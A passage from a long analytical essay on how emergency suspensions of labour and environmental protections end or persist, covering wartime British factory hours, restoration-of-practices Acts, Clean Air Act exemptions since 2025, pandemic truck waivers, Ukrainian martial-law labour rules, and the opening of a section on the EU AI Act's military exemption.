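### A modern test of the figures

Pencavel reanalysed Vernon's data with methods that nobody had in 1916. The main data set has 122 weekly observations on four groups from a large factory in the Midlands: about 140 women, 56 men and 15 youths. Their average weeks ranged from 24 hours to 72½. Pencavel fitted a curve in two parts, where *H* is the hours actually worked in a week:

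- below 49 hours, output = *a* + *b*(*H* − 24)
- from 49 hours, output = *c* + *b*(*H* − 49) − *d*(*H* − 49)²

The constant *a* sets the level for each group, and *c* makes the two parts meet at 49 hours. Each extra hour adds the same amount of output, *b*, until that point, after which each adds less than the one before, and *d* determines how quickly the gain shrinks. Output peaks at about 63 hours. An hour added to a 56-hour week adds half as much output as an hour added to a 40-hour week, and a 70-hour week produces about the same as a 56-hour one.

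Sunday work also reduced output. People who had no day of rest produced about 10% less than people who worked the same weekly hours with a day off. Pencavel's estimates imply that 48 hours over six days would produce slightly more output than 70 hours over seven.

These results strongly support the order of September 1916. A 60-hour week was close to the peak of the curve, so the government lost almost no output by returning to it. The results give less support to the Committee's most famous figure, a 9% gain in output from cutting a 66-hour week to 45 hours. If a 48-hour week only just matches a 70-hour one, a 45-hour week should produce about 5% less than the 70-hour week.

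The slow adjustment that Vernon described may explain part of the gap. Some of the short weeks in Pencavel's data were short because of holidays, illness or a lack of materials, and a worker used to 65 hours does not suddenly work at a 45-hour pace. The curve may therefore understate what a permanent cut could achieve. On the other hand, 13 months is long enough for workers and managers to improve for reasons unrelated to hours. A safe reading is that the women lost little or no output when they worked 21 fewer hours a week.

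The data are also few, as Pencavel admits, and leave out people who were too ill to come to work. Vernon similarly wrote in 1916 that his figures described the fittest workers, who had survived the long hours. Both omissions probably make long weeks look better than they were.

### Unions, labour supply and shells

Unions wanted shorter hours but had little power to get them, because the Munitions of War Act had banned strikes. Before the Somme offensive, the Ministry let a Vickers factory at Erith and a government factory at Huddersfield move from eight-hour to 12-hour shifts, despite union protests and questions in Parliament. Union members also disagreed among themselves. A Ministry official said in 1917 that the Ministry wanted to end overtime altogether but that the women objected to losing the pay. Union officials probably had more influence as witnesses, when they told the Committee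 that men were "fed up" and losing time because they needed rest.

A larger workforce made shorter hours easier, because a factory can replace overtime with an extra shift only if it can find the people. The number of women and girls in work grew by about 1.66 million between July 1914 and July 1918. But labour was still short when the limits returned. Conscription had begun in March 1916 and reached married men in May, and investigators blamed the shortage of workers when factories exceeded the recommended hours. Employers who are short of workers normally want longer hours from those they have, unless they believe longer hours do not help.

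The end of the worst shell shortage is the most plausible rival explanation, but it cannot explain the change without the evidence on output. In the spring of 1915 the army needed shells within weeks, so a reform that took three or four months to show results was no use to it. By the autumn of 1916 the government could plan for a long war, yet the supply departments were still worried enough to oppose the general order.

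The next war suggests that both mattered. In April 1940 Sir John Anderson told MPs that the government was determined to avoid "the mistaken policy of attempting to increase output by excessively long hours" (Hansard, 1940). Two months later, after the defeat in France, many factories were observing no limit on hours.

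## What came back after the wars and what did not

Britain had largely restored its limits on factory hours before the armistice of November 1918, once officials learned that exhausted workers produced less. Parliament repealed the wartime ban on strikes and lockouts on 21 November, ten days after the armistice, according to the Ministry of Labour's *Report on Conciliation and Arbitration* (1921). In January 1919, 460,000 people took part in industrial disputes, up from 93,000 a year earlier.

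Many of them wanted a shorter week, and employers in almost every trade had to negotiate over it. Engineering workers, who had typically worked 53 or 54 hours a week before the war, won a 47-hour week that January. The limit on their hours came back stricter than it had been before the war. The work rules that unions had given up took longer to return and required an Act of Parliament.

### The Treasury Agreement of March 1915

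In early 1915 the government wanted engineering firms to put women and unskilled men on machines that union custom reserved for skilled men. It had drafted a clause to outlaw strikes in munitions firms, but David Lloyd George, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, first tried to negotiate a voluntary agreement. He met union leaders at the Treasury on 17 March. Almost all the large unions joined the resulting agreement, apart from the miners and the main railway union.

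The unions agreed to avoid strikes and to relax any practice that restricted munitions output. In return, each change would apply only to war work, last only for the war and not weaken the union's claim to the old practice afterwards. Employers had to record every change. If a firm installed a newly invented machine, who ran it after the war would depend on the pre-war custom for similar work.

The government made only a weak promise, to use its influence to have the old conditions restored. The unions also would not carry out the bargain until the government limited their employers' profits. The Munitions of War Act limited those profits in July 1915 and treated the owner of every controlled establishment as having legally undertaken to restore the old practices.

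More than 5,000 firms eventually supplied over 30,000 records of changes. Most concerned women replacing men, or less skilled workers replacing skilled ones. Because customs were unwritten, a union that wanted to reclaim a lathe for its members in 1919 would otherwise have had to prove who had been allowed to run it in 1914.

### The Act of 1919

When the government met employers and unions two days after the armistice, it had already drafted a bill that would have required an employer to restore a practice only if most of the affected workers in the factory demanded it. A joint committee of employers and unions could not agree on the draft. The Ministry of Labour introduced another bill, then withdrew it so that the two sides could write their own. Their version became the Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act in August 1919.

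The Act gave employers two months, until 15 October, to restore any practice they had abandoned during the war and because of it. They then had to keep the practice for a year. The clause, printed in Hansard (1919), also required factories that had opened during the war to adopt the customs of the most similar pre-war factories. The Act did not cover industries that were new to the country.

Workers did not have to ask for restoration, and a union could prosecute a firm that employed none of the union's members. This protected workers who might have been afraid to ask, or whom the firm had already replaced. An employer who disobeyed faced a fine of £25 a day in the same munitions tribunals that had disciplined workers during the war. The complainant had to give a week's notice.

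A firm could keep its wartime methods if the union whose custom was at stake agreed. If a firm in a new factory or a new line of work had misunderstood its duty in good faith, the tribunal could explain the duty instead of imposing a fine, according to the text in Wolfe's *Labour Supply and Regulation* (1923).

In the second-reading debate (Hansard, *Restoration of Pre-War Practices (No. 3)*), one MP asked why customs that had never been statutory now needed a statute. The Labour MP J. R. Clynes, who had been at the Treasury in 1915, replied that the unions did not trust employers to restore them voluntarily. The Minister of Labour, Sir Robert Horne, said the government had given a pledge and had no other way to compel restoration. But he assured the House that the bill did not mean "a reversion to pre-war customs which impeded output". The unions had given up these customs because ministers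 thought they impeded output, so Horne was promising to restore them while hoping that the unions would not make full use of them.

### Few prosecutions

After more than a year, unions had brought only 22 cases. They withdrew four and won four of the other 18. Most disputes concerned women doing work that a union claimed for men, such as winding coils or making cores for castings. One employer lost for putting wounded ex-soldiers on skilled men's work.

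The Ministry of Labour took the small number of cases as ample proof that the Act had worked, and said that employers had restored the old practices in nearly every case where the workers wanted them. The small number of cases is not enough to show that the Act worked, because a union may decide not to prosecute when the firm has obeyed, when the two have made a deal, or when the union expects to lose. Officials had privately seen some reason for unions to expect to lose. Rubin (1989), in *Law as a Bargaining Weapon*, quotes the ministry's most senior civil servant as saying that a Scottish appeal judgment against the unions "certainly is not in harmony with the promises which were made". Another appeal ended with a £50 fine, equal to the full-rate penalty for two days' default.

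Still, the historian G. D. H. Cole, who had worked for the unions and had no reason to flatter the government, thought that employers had generally let the customs return because it was easier than resisting. The ministry's broader conclusion is therefore probably right. The unions were large, the strike ban had recently ended and the labour market was booming, so they might have won back many of these customs without a statute.

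The legal duty lasted only a year. By the time it ran out, the boom was ending, and the unions again had to rely on their own strength to defend their customs. In 1922 the engineering employers locked out the main engineering union in a dispute over managers' right to decide when overtime was necessary, and won. The pledge had restored the unions' position of 1914 but could not preserve it. Parliament repealed the expired Act in 1927.

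Restoration also hurt people who had taken no part in the bargain. Clynes reminded MPs that hundreds of thousands of workers did not belong to the unions that had negotiated it, and that many women now had to support a household. An amendment in July would have prevented a woman from being disqualified "by reason of her sex" from work she could do. The Speaker doubted that he could allow it because he thought, correctly, that it would negate the whole bill.

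### The pledge of 1942

Parliament gave the unions a similar pledge in the Second World War. The Restoration of Pre-War Trade Practices Act 1942 required employers to restore old practices within two months of the end of the war and keep them for 18 months, compared with one year in 1919. But the duty would begin only when the Minister of Labour appointed a date for the end of the war.

In December 1946 the minister, George Isaacs, said he would choose a day in December 1947 to mark the end of the war for the purposes of the Act (Hansard, 1946). By February 1948 the government had postponed the date to the end of that year (Hansard, 1948), and it kept postponing it a year at a time. The war had still not ended under the Act when Isaacs introduced an amending bill in November 1950, more than five years after Japan's surrender.

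Each postponement also had an odd side effect, as Isaacs explained (Hansard, 1950). Because the "war" was still going on, a firm that changed its practices in 1949 came under a duty to reverse the change as a wartime one. The new Act confined the duty to changes made before 15 August 1945, but it also removed the deadline for the duty to begin. A Conservative MP who supported the bill said it put restoration into "cold storage". Five days later, another speaker recalled a general hope that the minister would never have to issue the order, although the pledge would have to be honoured if the unions called on it (Hansard, 1950). They apparently never did, and the *Statute Law (Repeals) Act 1986* repealed both Acts.

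The unions had agreed to every postponement of the promised restoration. They had wanted the old rules mainly as a defence against unemployment, which was now very low. Many of the less skilled workers who had entered skilled trades were by then union members. Women still did jobs in engineering and passenger transport that custom had once reserved for men, so not restoring the old rules helped some of the people whom restoration had hurt in 1919. Isaacs thought neither side wanted to go back.

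The drafting would have mattered much more if the two sides had disagreed. In 1919 the duty began two months after the Act passed, whatever ministers thought by then. Under the 1942 Act, a union that wanted its rule back first had to persuade the minister to declare the war over.

### The two-shift system

The clearest British case of wartime relief that lasted is a smaller one, the permission for factories to employ women in two daily shifts. Before 1914 the Factory Acts limited both the number of hours a woman could work and the span of the day in which she could work them, so a factory could not employ one group of women from six in the morning until two and another from two until ten at night. During the war the Home Office allowed such shifts under section 150 and Regulation 6A. Many women were still working them in August 1920, when an MP asked what would happen to these women once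 the wartime powers expired (Hansard, 1920).

The answer was the Employment of Women, Young Persons and Children Act 1920. The same statute that gave effect to a new international ban on women's night work also let the Home Secretary authorise two day shifts for women and for young persons of 16 or over. Section 2, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, set several conditions:

- The employer and a majority of the workers concerned had to apply together.
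- Shifts could average no more than eight hours, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. on weekdays and 6 a.m. and 2 p.m. on Saturdays.
- The Home Secretary had to publish each order and could revoke it if the firm broke its conditions or abused the system.
- Organisations representing most of an industry's employers and workers could jointly have the power withdrawn from that industry.
- The power, and every order made under it, would expire after five years.

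Parliament kept renewing the power through the annual bill for expiring laws. By March 1926 the Home Office had issued 537 orders under it, and the Home Secretary intended to go on using it for as long as Parliament continued it (Hansard, 1926). That August an MP asked for an inquiry before the next renewal (Hansard, 1926). Ten years later a minister told the House that the "temporary provisions" were still in force and that about 36,000 women and young persons were working under them (Hansard). The *Employment of Women and Young Persons Act, 1936* then made the system permanent.

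This is the route the first section called permanence. Each step looked reasonable, because factories had organised around the shifts and women would have lost jobs if the power had lapsed. But the relief had also changed since the war. A two-shift worker had an eight-hour day, well below the maximum in the old Factory Acts, and from 1936 workers in an existing factory had to approve the change in a secret ballot, according to Hansard's *Employment of Women and Young Persons Bill* (1936). Two-shift workers did lose protection against starting very early or finishing late.

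The system also did not spread through the whole economy. In the wool industry, the Home Office had granted 14 applications under the 1936 Act by December 1938, covering about 120 women, and 11 of them were for limited periods. Practically all of the industry's earlier authorisations had lapsed (Hansard, 1938), so a legal power can become permanent even when most of the firms that used it go back to their old timetable.

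### When the American relaxations ended

The number of American states that had ended their wartime relaxations by 1946 is uncertain. Utah's had lapsed by 1 April 1945. New York's dispensations lasted six months, so the last would have expired within six months of the commissioner's final decision.

Most of the other relaxations compared earlier ran until the end of an emergency, which could come late. President Truman did not proclaim the end of hostilities until 31 December 1946, and the national emergencies that President Roosevelt declared in 1939 and 1941 formally continued until April 1952. A relaxation tied to the national emergency could therefore have outlived the fighting by more than six years, unless the state had its own definition or acted sooner.

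Officials seem to have expected the relaxations to end. In February 1946 the federal Women's Bureau issued a *Summary of State labor laws for women* (1946) that covered the basic standards and left out "temporary wartime modifications". The omission is evidence of how the bureau regarded them, but it does not show that any particular state had repealed them. The record is clearer for New Zealand, which suspended labour legislation for butchers and grocers by named orders in 1942 and 1943 and revoked those orders by name in March 1946, as the New Zealand Gazette's *Labour and Price Regulations* lists.

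The special limits on women's hours did disappear in both Britain and the United States, but only decades later, chiefly because they conflicted with laws against sex discrimination. The wartime suspensions had little to do with it.

### Asbestos in the shipyards

Some wartime harm continued long after the rules returned to normal. American shipyards employed about 1.7 million people at their peak in 1943 and roughly 4.5 million over the whole war. The yards insulated the pipes and boilers of warships with asbestos. Workers sawed it, mixed it into cement and tore it out during repairs, often in closed compartments where welders and electricians breathed the same dust.

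Doctors already knew that heavy asbestos exposure scarred the lungs. In 1943 the Navy and the Maritime Commission issued safety standards that called for contract shipyards to separate dusty work, ventilate it or supply respirators, and examine the workers. Yards appear to have followed this advice unevenly. The speed and crowding of wartime work made the hazard much larger, but the war did not suspend a strong asbestos law, because hardly any existed.

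The wartime study *A Health Survey of Pipe Covering Operations in Constructing Naval Vessels* (Walter Fleischer and colleagues, 1946) examined 1,074 pipe coverers and found only three with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. It concluded that the trade was relatively safe. But nearly all of the men had done the work for less than ten years, and asbestos diseases commonly take 20 years or more to appear.

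By the 1970s the damage from wartime shipyard work was visible. *Lung Cancer after Employment in Shipyards during World War II* (Blot et al., 1978) compared lung cancer patients in coastal Georgia with other people from the same area. Those who had worked in wartime shipyards had about 1.6 times the usual risk, after allowing for smoking, although most had worked there only a short time. *Occupational Exposure to Asbestos* (Nicholson, Perkel and Selikoff, 1982) estimated that past exposure to asbestos at work was causing about 8,200 cancer deaths a year in the United States, and that the number would rise until about 2000. That figure covers every trade, but the wartime shipyards were among the largest sources of exposure.

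A Home Office official in 1916 could see within months that long hours were reducing shell output, but shipyard managers in 1943 could not have learned about these cancers from production figures. By the time the evidence arrived, changing the rules could not help the people who had built the ships.

### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs offers the best-known general theory of what survives a crisis. He argues that the American government grew in the twentieth century largely through emergencies. It expanded sharply in each one and contracted afterwards, but stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis.

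The mechanism begins when the public demands that the government act in a crisis. Officials then prefer commands to taxes, because commands hide the cost. A conscript army looks cheaper in the budget than volunteers at market wages, though the conscripts pay the difference. When the crisis ends, some agencies, statutes and court rulings remain, along with people who have a stake in them. More important for Higgs, people who have lived under controls they would once have thought intolerable accept them more readily next time.

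Higgs's evidence is mostly historical. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 stayed on the books, and Roosevelt relied on it to close the banks in 1933. The War Finance Corporation of 1918 was a model for the agency that lent to failing banks and railways in the Depression. During the Second World War the number of Americans who paid income tax rose from about 4 million to more than 40 million, and employers began to deduct it from wages, which they still do. Higgs also offers evidence that a crisis alone is not enough for his ratchet. The depression of the 1890s was severe but left no comparable growth in government, because the people in power did not believe in intervention.

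Public spending gives the thesis mixed support. American federal spending was just under 10% of national output in 1940, about 43% at the wartime peak and about 11% in 1948. By this measure, nearly all of the expansion was reversed. Spending then rose to about a fifth of output during the Korean War, but it is hard to say how much of that rise was due to habits from the previous war and how much to the Soviet Union.

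*War Making and State Making* (Karen Rasler and William Thompson, 1985) tested the question statistically with long runs of spending and tax data for Britain, the United States, France and Japan. It found that the largest wars, fought among the leading powers, tended to raise both spending and taxes permanently, while smaller wars usually had only temporary effects. Higgs can fairly reply that budgets are the wrong measure, since he is mainly interested in the reach of government authority, and a price control costs the treasury almost nothing. But that makes his version harder to test, because there is no agreed way to measure authority.

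In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a book about civil liberties, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the idea of a general ratchet. They object that its supporters rarely explain why change should stick in only one direction. If inertia preserves emergency measures after a war, it should also help preserve ordinary rules at the start of one. Courts, legislators and voters often react against emergency powers once the danger has passed. Americans also had broader civil liberties at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning, despite two world wars and the Cold War, which would be strange if every emergency permanently reduced them.

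They are persuasive against a universal law that wartime changes last, and the British record supports them. The strike ban ended within days of the armistice, and most of the longer hours had ended before it. The inference that no wartime changes last is much less persuasive. The two-shift orders lasted because firms and workers had come to depend on them, which is quite close to the mechanism Higgs describes.

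Neither side of this debate quite answers the question about protections, because Higgs is explaining the growth of state power. A limit on working hours is a state power over employers, and that power shrinks when a government suspends the limit. Taken literally, his thesis might even predict that labour protections grow in a crisis. One of his examples is the Adamson Act of 1916, which gave American railway workers an eight-hour day when they threatened a national strike.

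The power to suspend a protection can also outlast the suspension. Britain's emergency clause and Regulation 59 both remained in force long after most factories had returned to ordinary limits on hours. Higgs's ratchet fits these powers fairly well, but it is much less useful for explaining whether a woman in a Leeds cartridge factory got her evenings and Sundays back.

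## Emergency and national-security exemptions since 2020

In 1970 Congress gave American presidents the power to exempt factories and power stations from limits on toxic air pollution, but no president used it until April 2025. By October 2026 President Trump had exempted 202 facilities, many of which had no obvious connection to the armed forces.

Since 2020 the United States has also lifted limits on truck drivers' hours during a pandemic, Ukraine has rewritten its labour law during an invasion, and the European Commission has proposed relaxing several rules so that Europe can rearm. These emergencies differ greatly in size, so together with the Clean Air Act exemptions they offer a rough test of what makes an exemption spread. If the size of the emergency mattered most, Ukraine's exemptions should be the widest and the Clean Air Act's among the narrowest.

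### The clause in the Clean Air Act

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous pollutants such as benzene and asbestos. When the agency tightens a limit after reviewing the available technology, existing plants must comply within three years. The EPA can give a plant one extra year only if the plant needs the time to install equipment. If the agency reconsiders a rule, it can suspend the rule for at most three months, according to Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which began one of the lawsuits over the exemptions.

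The president has a broader power under section 112(i)(4). He may exempt "any stationary source" (a fixed source of pollution, such as a factory) for up to two years if he determines that the technology to meet the standard is "not available" and that the exemption is "in the national security interests of the United States". He can renew the exemption for two years at a time and must report each one to Congress. The clause does not require a war or a declared emergency.

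Such a clause has sensible uses. Suppose a new limit required a filter that nobody yet made, and the only factory producing a certain rocket fuel would have to close without it. The president could keep the factory open while someone developed the filter.

### Exemptions by email

In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider several pollution rules. Meanwhile, companies had until the end of the month to request a presidential exemption by email. Olalde (2026), in *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules*, describes at least 3,000 pages of the resulting correspondence, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained through public records requests. The EPA said its air-quality experts had played no meaningful part in deciding which facilities qualified.

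Trump issued seven proclamations in 2025 that exempted more than 180 facilities in six industries. These included 71 coal-fired power stations, about a third of the total, and 50 chemical plants, nearly a quarter of those under the relevant rule. Almost half of the commercial plants that sterilise medical equipment were also exempted, as were one of the country's two main copper smelters and every plant that processes taconite, an iron ore, or makes coke for steel.

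Another proclamation in July 2026 raised the number of exempt chemical plants from 50 to 70, or about a third of the industry. In a New York Times investigation, *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, Lipton and Joselow (2026) counted 202 exempt facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico. About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one.

No company in the coke or taconite industry has to follow the new requirements while the exemption lasts. But the proclamations mostly concern updates that the EPA made in 2024. An exempt chemical plant still has to meet older standards, some of which date from 1994.

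### What national security covered

The administration's national-security argument is strongest for steel, because warships and armoured vehicles need it and most American steelmaking from iron ore needs coke. The EPA says that iron and steel are essential to the defence industry, homeland security and critical infrastructure (Bloomberg Law, *Trump’s New Use of Exemptions to Aid Steel Faces Legal Hurdles*, 2025).

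The same argument is harder to make for a quarter of the chemical industry. These plants make ingredients for plastics, rubber, paint and pesticides, and the plaintiffs point out that demand is growing largely because of cars and packaging in countries such as India and Brazil. Some of the plants surely supply the military too. But the clause sets no minimum share of output that the military must buy, so a plant could qualify whether the military bought 90% of its output or 1%. Britain's national-interest test of 1915 had the same weakness.

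The American Iron and Steel Institute, a trade group, also said that delaying the steel rules would let the EPA revise them using accurate data and reasonable assumptions. If the 2024 limits did rest on poor data, that would be a good reason to change them through the usual public process, but it has little to do with national security.

### Whether the technology was available

The government has more difficulty with the first condition. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, an article by one of the lawyers suing over the exemptions, says that some coal plants and sterilisers had already reported emissions low enough to meet the new limits. It also reports that in October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke plants would not "face significant immediate compliance challenges", and that six weeks later the president determined that the technology they needed was not available.

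The lawyer has a stake in the case, but the evidence about the coke plants comes from the EPA's public rulemaking. Lipton and Joselow, who reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents, also concluded that the equipment was readily accessible.

Many of the requirements for chemical plants are practices, such as checking pumps for leaks. The government replies that "technology" includes processes and techniques as well as equipment, and it can cite a definition elsewhere in the Act that supports this reading. It also argues that a technology counts as unavailable if plants need more time to comply. This second argument is less convincing, because Congress had already set a one-year limit on the extra time the EPA could give a plant that needed it.

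### The claim that courts cannot review the decision

The government's main defence is that a court should not consider any of this evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in January, argues that the Clean Air Act sets out detailed procedures for challenging the EPA but none for challenging the president. The Act requires a report to Congress, so on this view Congress should supervise the exemptions.

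The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (May 2026) argues that even if a court could hear the case, it could check only whether the president made the required determination, and that the proclamations show he did. The memorandum adds that he did not have to name the missing technology or consider each plant separately, and that because the clause refers to "any" source, he could exempt "any or all" of them.

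The precedents help the government quite a lot. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court said that courts should not review how a president uses a discretionary power unless Congress has expressly provided for it. The plaintiffs accuse an official of acting entirely outside the law, and in 2025 the Court called this type of lawsuit "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt unlikely to succeed.

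The government is less persuasive when it describes what would follow if it won. In its May filing, it calls the exemption a minor power that lasts "at most two years", although it acknowledged in its January filing that the president can keep renewing it. It also says that the plaintiffs could go to an appeals court if the EPA took a final action that relied on an exemption, but elsewhere in the same filing it says that exemptions take effect without any EPA action. If the government won, a president could exempt a plant that already met the standard, and only Congress could do anything about it.

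### The lawsuits and the rewriting of the rules

By the summer of 2026 no court had ruled on whether any of the exemptions was lawful. The first case, over the coal plants, began in June 2025. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*, Judge Paul Friedman put it on hold that September because the EPA was planning to repeal the underlying rule, which would make the dispute moot. The plaintiffs warned that this would let the agency "perpetually dodge review", and 12 states supported them, but Friedman refused to restart the case. In February 2026 the government told him that the EPA had taken its final action. The case was still on hold in July.

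Four later lawsuits concern exemptions for chemical plants, coke ovens, taconite processing and sterilisers. In March 2026 another judge consolidated the four cases to decide the preliminary questions they share, including whether a court can review the exemptions at all. The cases then moved to Friedman as well.

The delay matters because the EPA is changing the rules in the meantime. *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled* (Gardiner, 2026) reports that the administration is working to rewrite the 2024 chemical rule. Lipton and Joselow found that Aaron Szabo, the head of the EPA's air office, who helped handle the exemption requests, had previously lobbied for a medical-device trade group. At one meeting with EPA staff, industry executives supplied the agenda and effectively ran the discussion.

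Britain's two-shift system became permanent through repeated renewals, but relief under the two-year exemption can become permanent without renewal if the agency removes the requirement before the exemption ends.

The effects on health are harder to establish. *A Free Pass to Polluters*, by NRDC, an environmental group suing over the exemptions, attributes a surge in coal pollution in 2025 to them. But the coal exemptions were due to start in July 2027, when the new limits would have taken effect, so they excused no plant from those limits in 2025. They could still have affected decisions that year, and the plaintiffs say government records show coal plants abandoning investment in pollution controls.

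A sterilisation plant near Richmond, Virginia, received an exemption in July 2025. In April 2026 a faulty valve there released 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas, which was more than the plant's permit allowed in a year. The leak shows why neighbours wanted monitors along the site's boundary, but the new rule gave plants until 2027 to install them.

### Truck drivers' hours during the pandemic

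American truck drivers may normally drive up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and must then take ten hours off. They also have a weekly limit, typically 60 hours on duty in seven days or 70 in eight. On 13 March 2020, the day the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration lifted these limits for drivers carrying emergency supplies. The agency had often lifted them for a region after a hurricane, but never for the whole country.

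The waiver covered medical supplies, masks, disinfectant and food to restock shops. Within a week the agency added fuel and some raw materials. Companies did not have to apply, so a driver hauling hand sanitiser could keep driving.

A driver who added a few boxes of masks to an ordinary load still had to obey the limits. If a driver asked for rest, the company had to allow at least ten hours off, and the rules on licences and drug testing stayed in force.

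The first waiver lasted about a month. The agency then extended it repeatedly, usually for one to three months, and changed the list of goods as the shortages changed. In June 2020 it dropped food and fuel but included livestock. It restored groceries later that year and added vaccines in December. From the autumn of 2021 companies had to report each month on how they had used the waiver. The waiver ended in October 2022, about 31 months after it began.

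By then the worst of the emergency had passed, and the waiver had probably lasted longer than it needed to. But it did end, and the agency later narrowed its standing emergency rule. Since a 2023 reform, a state governor's emergency declaration has normally brought 14 days of automatic relief instead of 30, and that relief has covered only the limits on hours instead of a much longer list of safety rules.

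National crash figures cannot show whether the waiver was dangerous, because they do not separate trucks that were using it from those that weren't. Deaths in crashes involving large trucks rose about 17%, from roughly 5,000 in 2020 to roughly 5,800 in 2021, according to federal figures. They rose slightly in 2022 and fell in 2023, after the waiver had ended. This pattern is consistent with tired drivers causing more crashes, but deaths on American roads as a whole also rose sharply in 2021 and fell in 2023, and freight traffic recovered over the same period.

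### Ukraine's labour law under martial law

Ukraine declared martial law on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded. Three weeks later its parliament passed a law on employment during martial law. The law let employers raise the working week from 40 hours to 60, cut weekly rest to 24 hours and require work on public holidays. Employers could also move people to different work without their consent, dismiss them while they were on sick leave, and suspend parts of a collective agreement. If the war made work impossible, an employer could suspend the employment contract.

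The law applied to employers in general, including those that made nothing for the army. Such broad coverage was understandable in March 2022, when Russian troops were outside Kyiv and millions had fled their homes. A bakery that had lost half its staff might have needed a 60-hour week as badly as an ammunition factory.

In July 2022, parliament restricted the 60-hour week to people working in critical infrastructure, such as defence and essential services for the population. The war was far from over, but the front had moved away from the capital and many businesses had reopened. Britain took about two years to make a similar change in the First World War.

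A second law, in force from August 2022, weakened other protections. It let firms with up to 250 employees agree terms with individual workers that replaced much of the ordinary labour code, including rules on hours, leave and dismissal. It also applied to highly paid employees of larger firms. Unions and other critics said it could cover about 70% of the workforce. Workers had to consent, but unemployment was very high in 2022, and those who needed a job had little power to refuse.

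The bill for this law had been in parliament since 2021, before the full-scale invasion, and was not originally limited to wartime. After strong opposition from unions, legislators confined it to the period of martial law. Another law of July 2022 permitted contracts without fixed hours and did not have this time limit. As safeguards, it allowed an employer to use these contracts for no more than a tenth of its workforce and required pay for at least 32 hours a month.

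Martial law has no fixed end date, because parliament renews it, usually for 90 days at a time. Small firms could therefore use the special contracts for years, and by then both sides might see them as normal.

### Europe's defence readiness proposals

The European Union's case involves preparing for a war. In June 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a package called the Defence Readiness Omnibus. European governments were planning a large increase in military spending, and the Commission wanted factories to be able to expand before 2030.

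The proposal on permits would require authorities to decide within 60 days on projects that count as contributing to defence readiness. A company wanting to build an explosives factory would deal with a single contact point. At present it may need separate environmental, planning and safety approvals that take years to obtain.

EU chemicals law already lets a national government exempt a substance in specific cases where defence requires it. The Commission proposed to make these exemptions broader and easier to use. Factories could then keep using a restricted chemical in ammunition, for example, while they looked for a substitute.

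The Commission was more cautious about working time. An EU directive of 2003 limits the average working week to 48 hours but contains several exceptions, and governments can let individual workers opt out of the limit. The Commission left the directive unchanged and pointed to the flexibility it already gave governments. European unions objected even to this, because they feared governments would treat it as encouragement to lengthen hours.

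The measures on permits and chemicals need the approval of the European Parliament and the national governments. They had not become law by the end of 2025, and the final versions may differ from the Commission's.

How much the faster permits cover will depend on what counts as defence readiness. A nitric acid plant can supply both explosives and fertiliser, and a stronger railway bridge can carry both tanks and commuters. If the whole plant or bridge qualifies, the faster permit will cover its civilian use too. The project would still need a permit, though, and a faster decision weakens a rule less than an exemption does.

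### The size of the emergency and the wording of the clause

| Case | Trigger | Who received relief | Duration | Who could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | The president's findings on technology and national security | Named facilities in six industries | Two years, renewable | Congress, through reports; the role of the courts is in dispute | Grew from 2025 to 2026 while the EPA changed the rules |
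| Truck hours | The Covid-19 emergency | Any company carrying listed goods | 31 months, through repeated extensions | The agency, at each extension | Changed with the shortages, then ended |
| Ukraine's labour law | Martial law | Employers in general, then critical infrastructure for the longest hours; small firms under a second law | Until martial law ends | Parliament, and inspectors with reduced powers | Longer hours narrowed; individual contracts spread |
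| EU defence readiness | Rearmament | Projects and substances needed for defence | No fixed end for most measures | National authorities and courts | Not yet law at the end of 2025 |

The breadth of these exemptions did not always match the severity of the emergency. Ukraine faced the gravest emergency and has probably exempted the largest share of its economy from a rule. In the United States, Covid-19 killed more than a million people, yet the truck waiver mainly covered goods in short supply and then ended. The Clean Air Act proclamations covered whole industries, although they did not depend on any comparable emergency.

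The wording explains this difference fairly well. The truck waiver listed the goods it covered and expired unless the agency renewed it, so officials had to keep deciding whether the shortages justified it. The Clean Air Act clause also has an expiry date and two apparently strict conditions, but the president judges whether they are met. If the government is right about the courts, those conditions may exclude almost nobody.

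Ukraine offers a closer comparison because its two main laws applied during the same war. Parliament restricted the 60-hour week according to what a workplace did, so most shops and offices no longer qualified. The law on individual contracts applied mainly according to how many people a firm employed, which had nothing to do with defence, so it covered most of the private economy.

The power in section 112(i)(4) dates from 1970, but no president used it before 2025, even during the last years of the Vietnam War, the last two decades of the Cold War or the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its wording therefore cannot explain the timing. The difference in 2025 was that the administration wanted to remove the pollution rules anyway. Some Ukrainian legislators had also wanted looser employment contracts before the invasion. In both countries, the exemption spread furthest where it served a policy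 that its supporters already favoured.

The truck regulator had also wanted changes before its emergency began. In 2019 it proposed more flexible rules on rest breaks and short journeys, which took effect in September 2020 after public consultation. These changes outlasted the waiver but were much smaller, and they left the 11-hour driving limit in place.

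## Emergency and military clauses in AI rules

The European Union's AI Act has a military exemption, an emergency clause and a limit on AI delegation. A firm that sells a "high-risk" AI system must design it so that people can oversee, overrule and stop it, and an organisation that uses one must assign competent staff to do so. High-risk uses include assessing benefit claims, sorting job applicants and controlling electricity supply, so the Act covers both the caseworker and the grid operator from the first section.

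### The European military exemption

*Article 2* of the AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them, so a private contractor that runs a targeting system is as exempt as the army that hired it. *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, gives the reason that the first section called more principled: defence already has its own body of international law.

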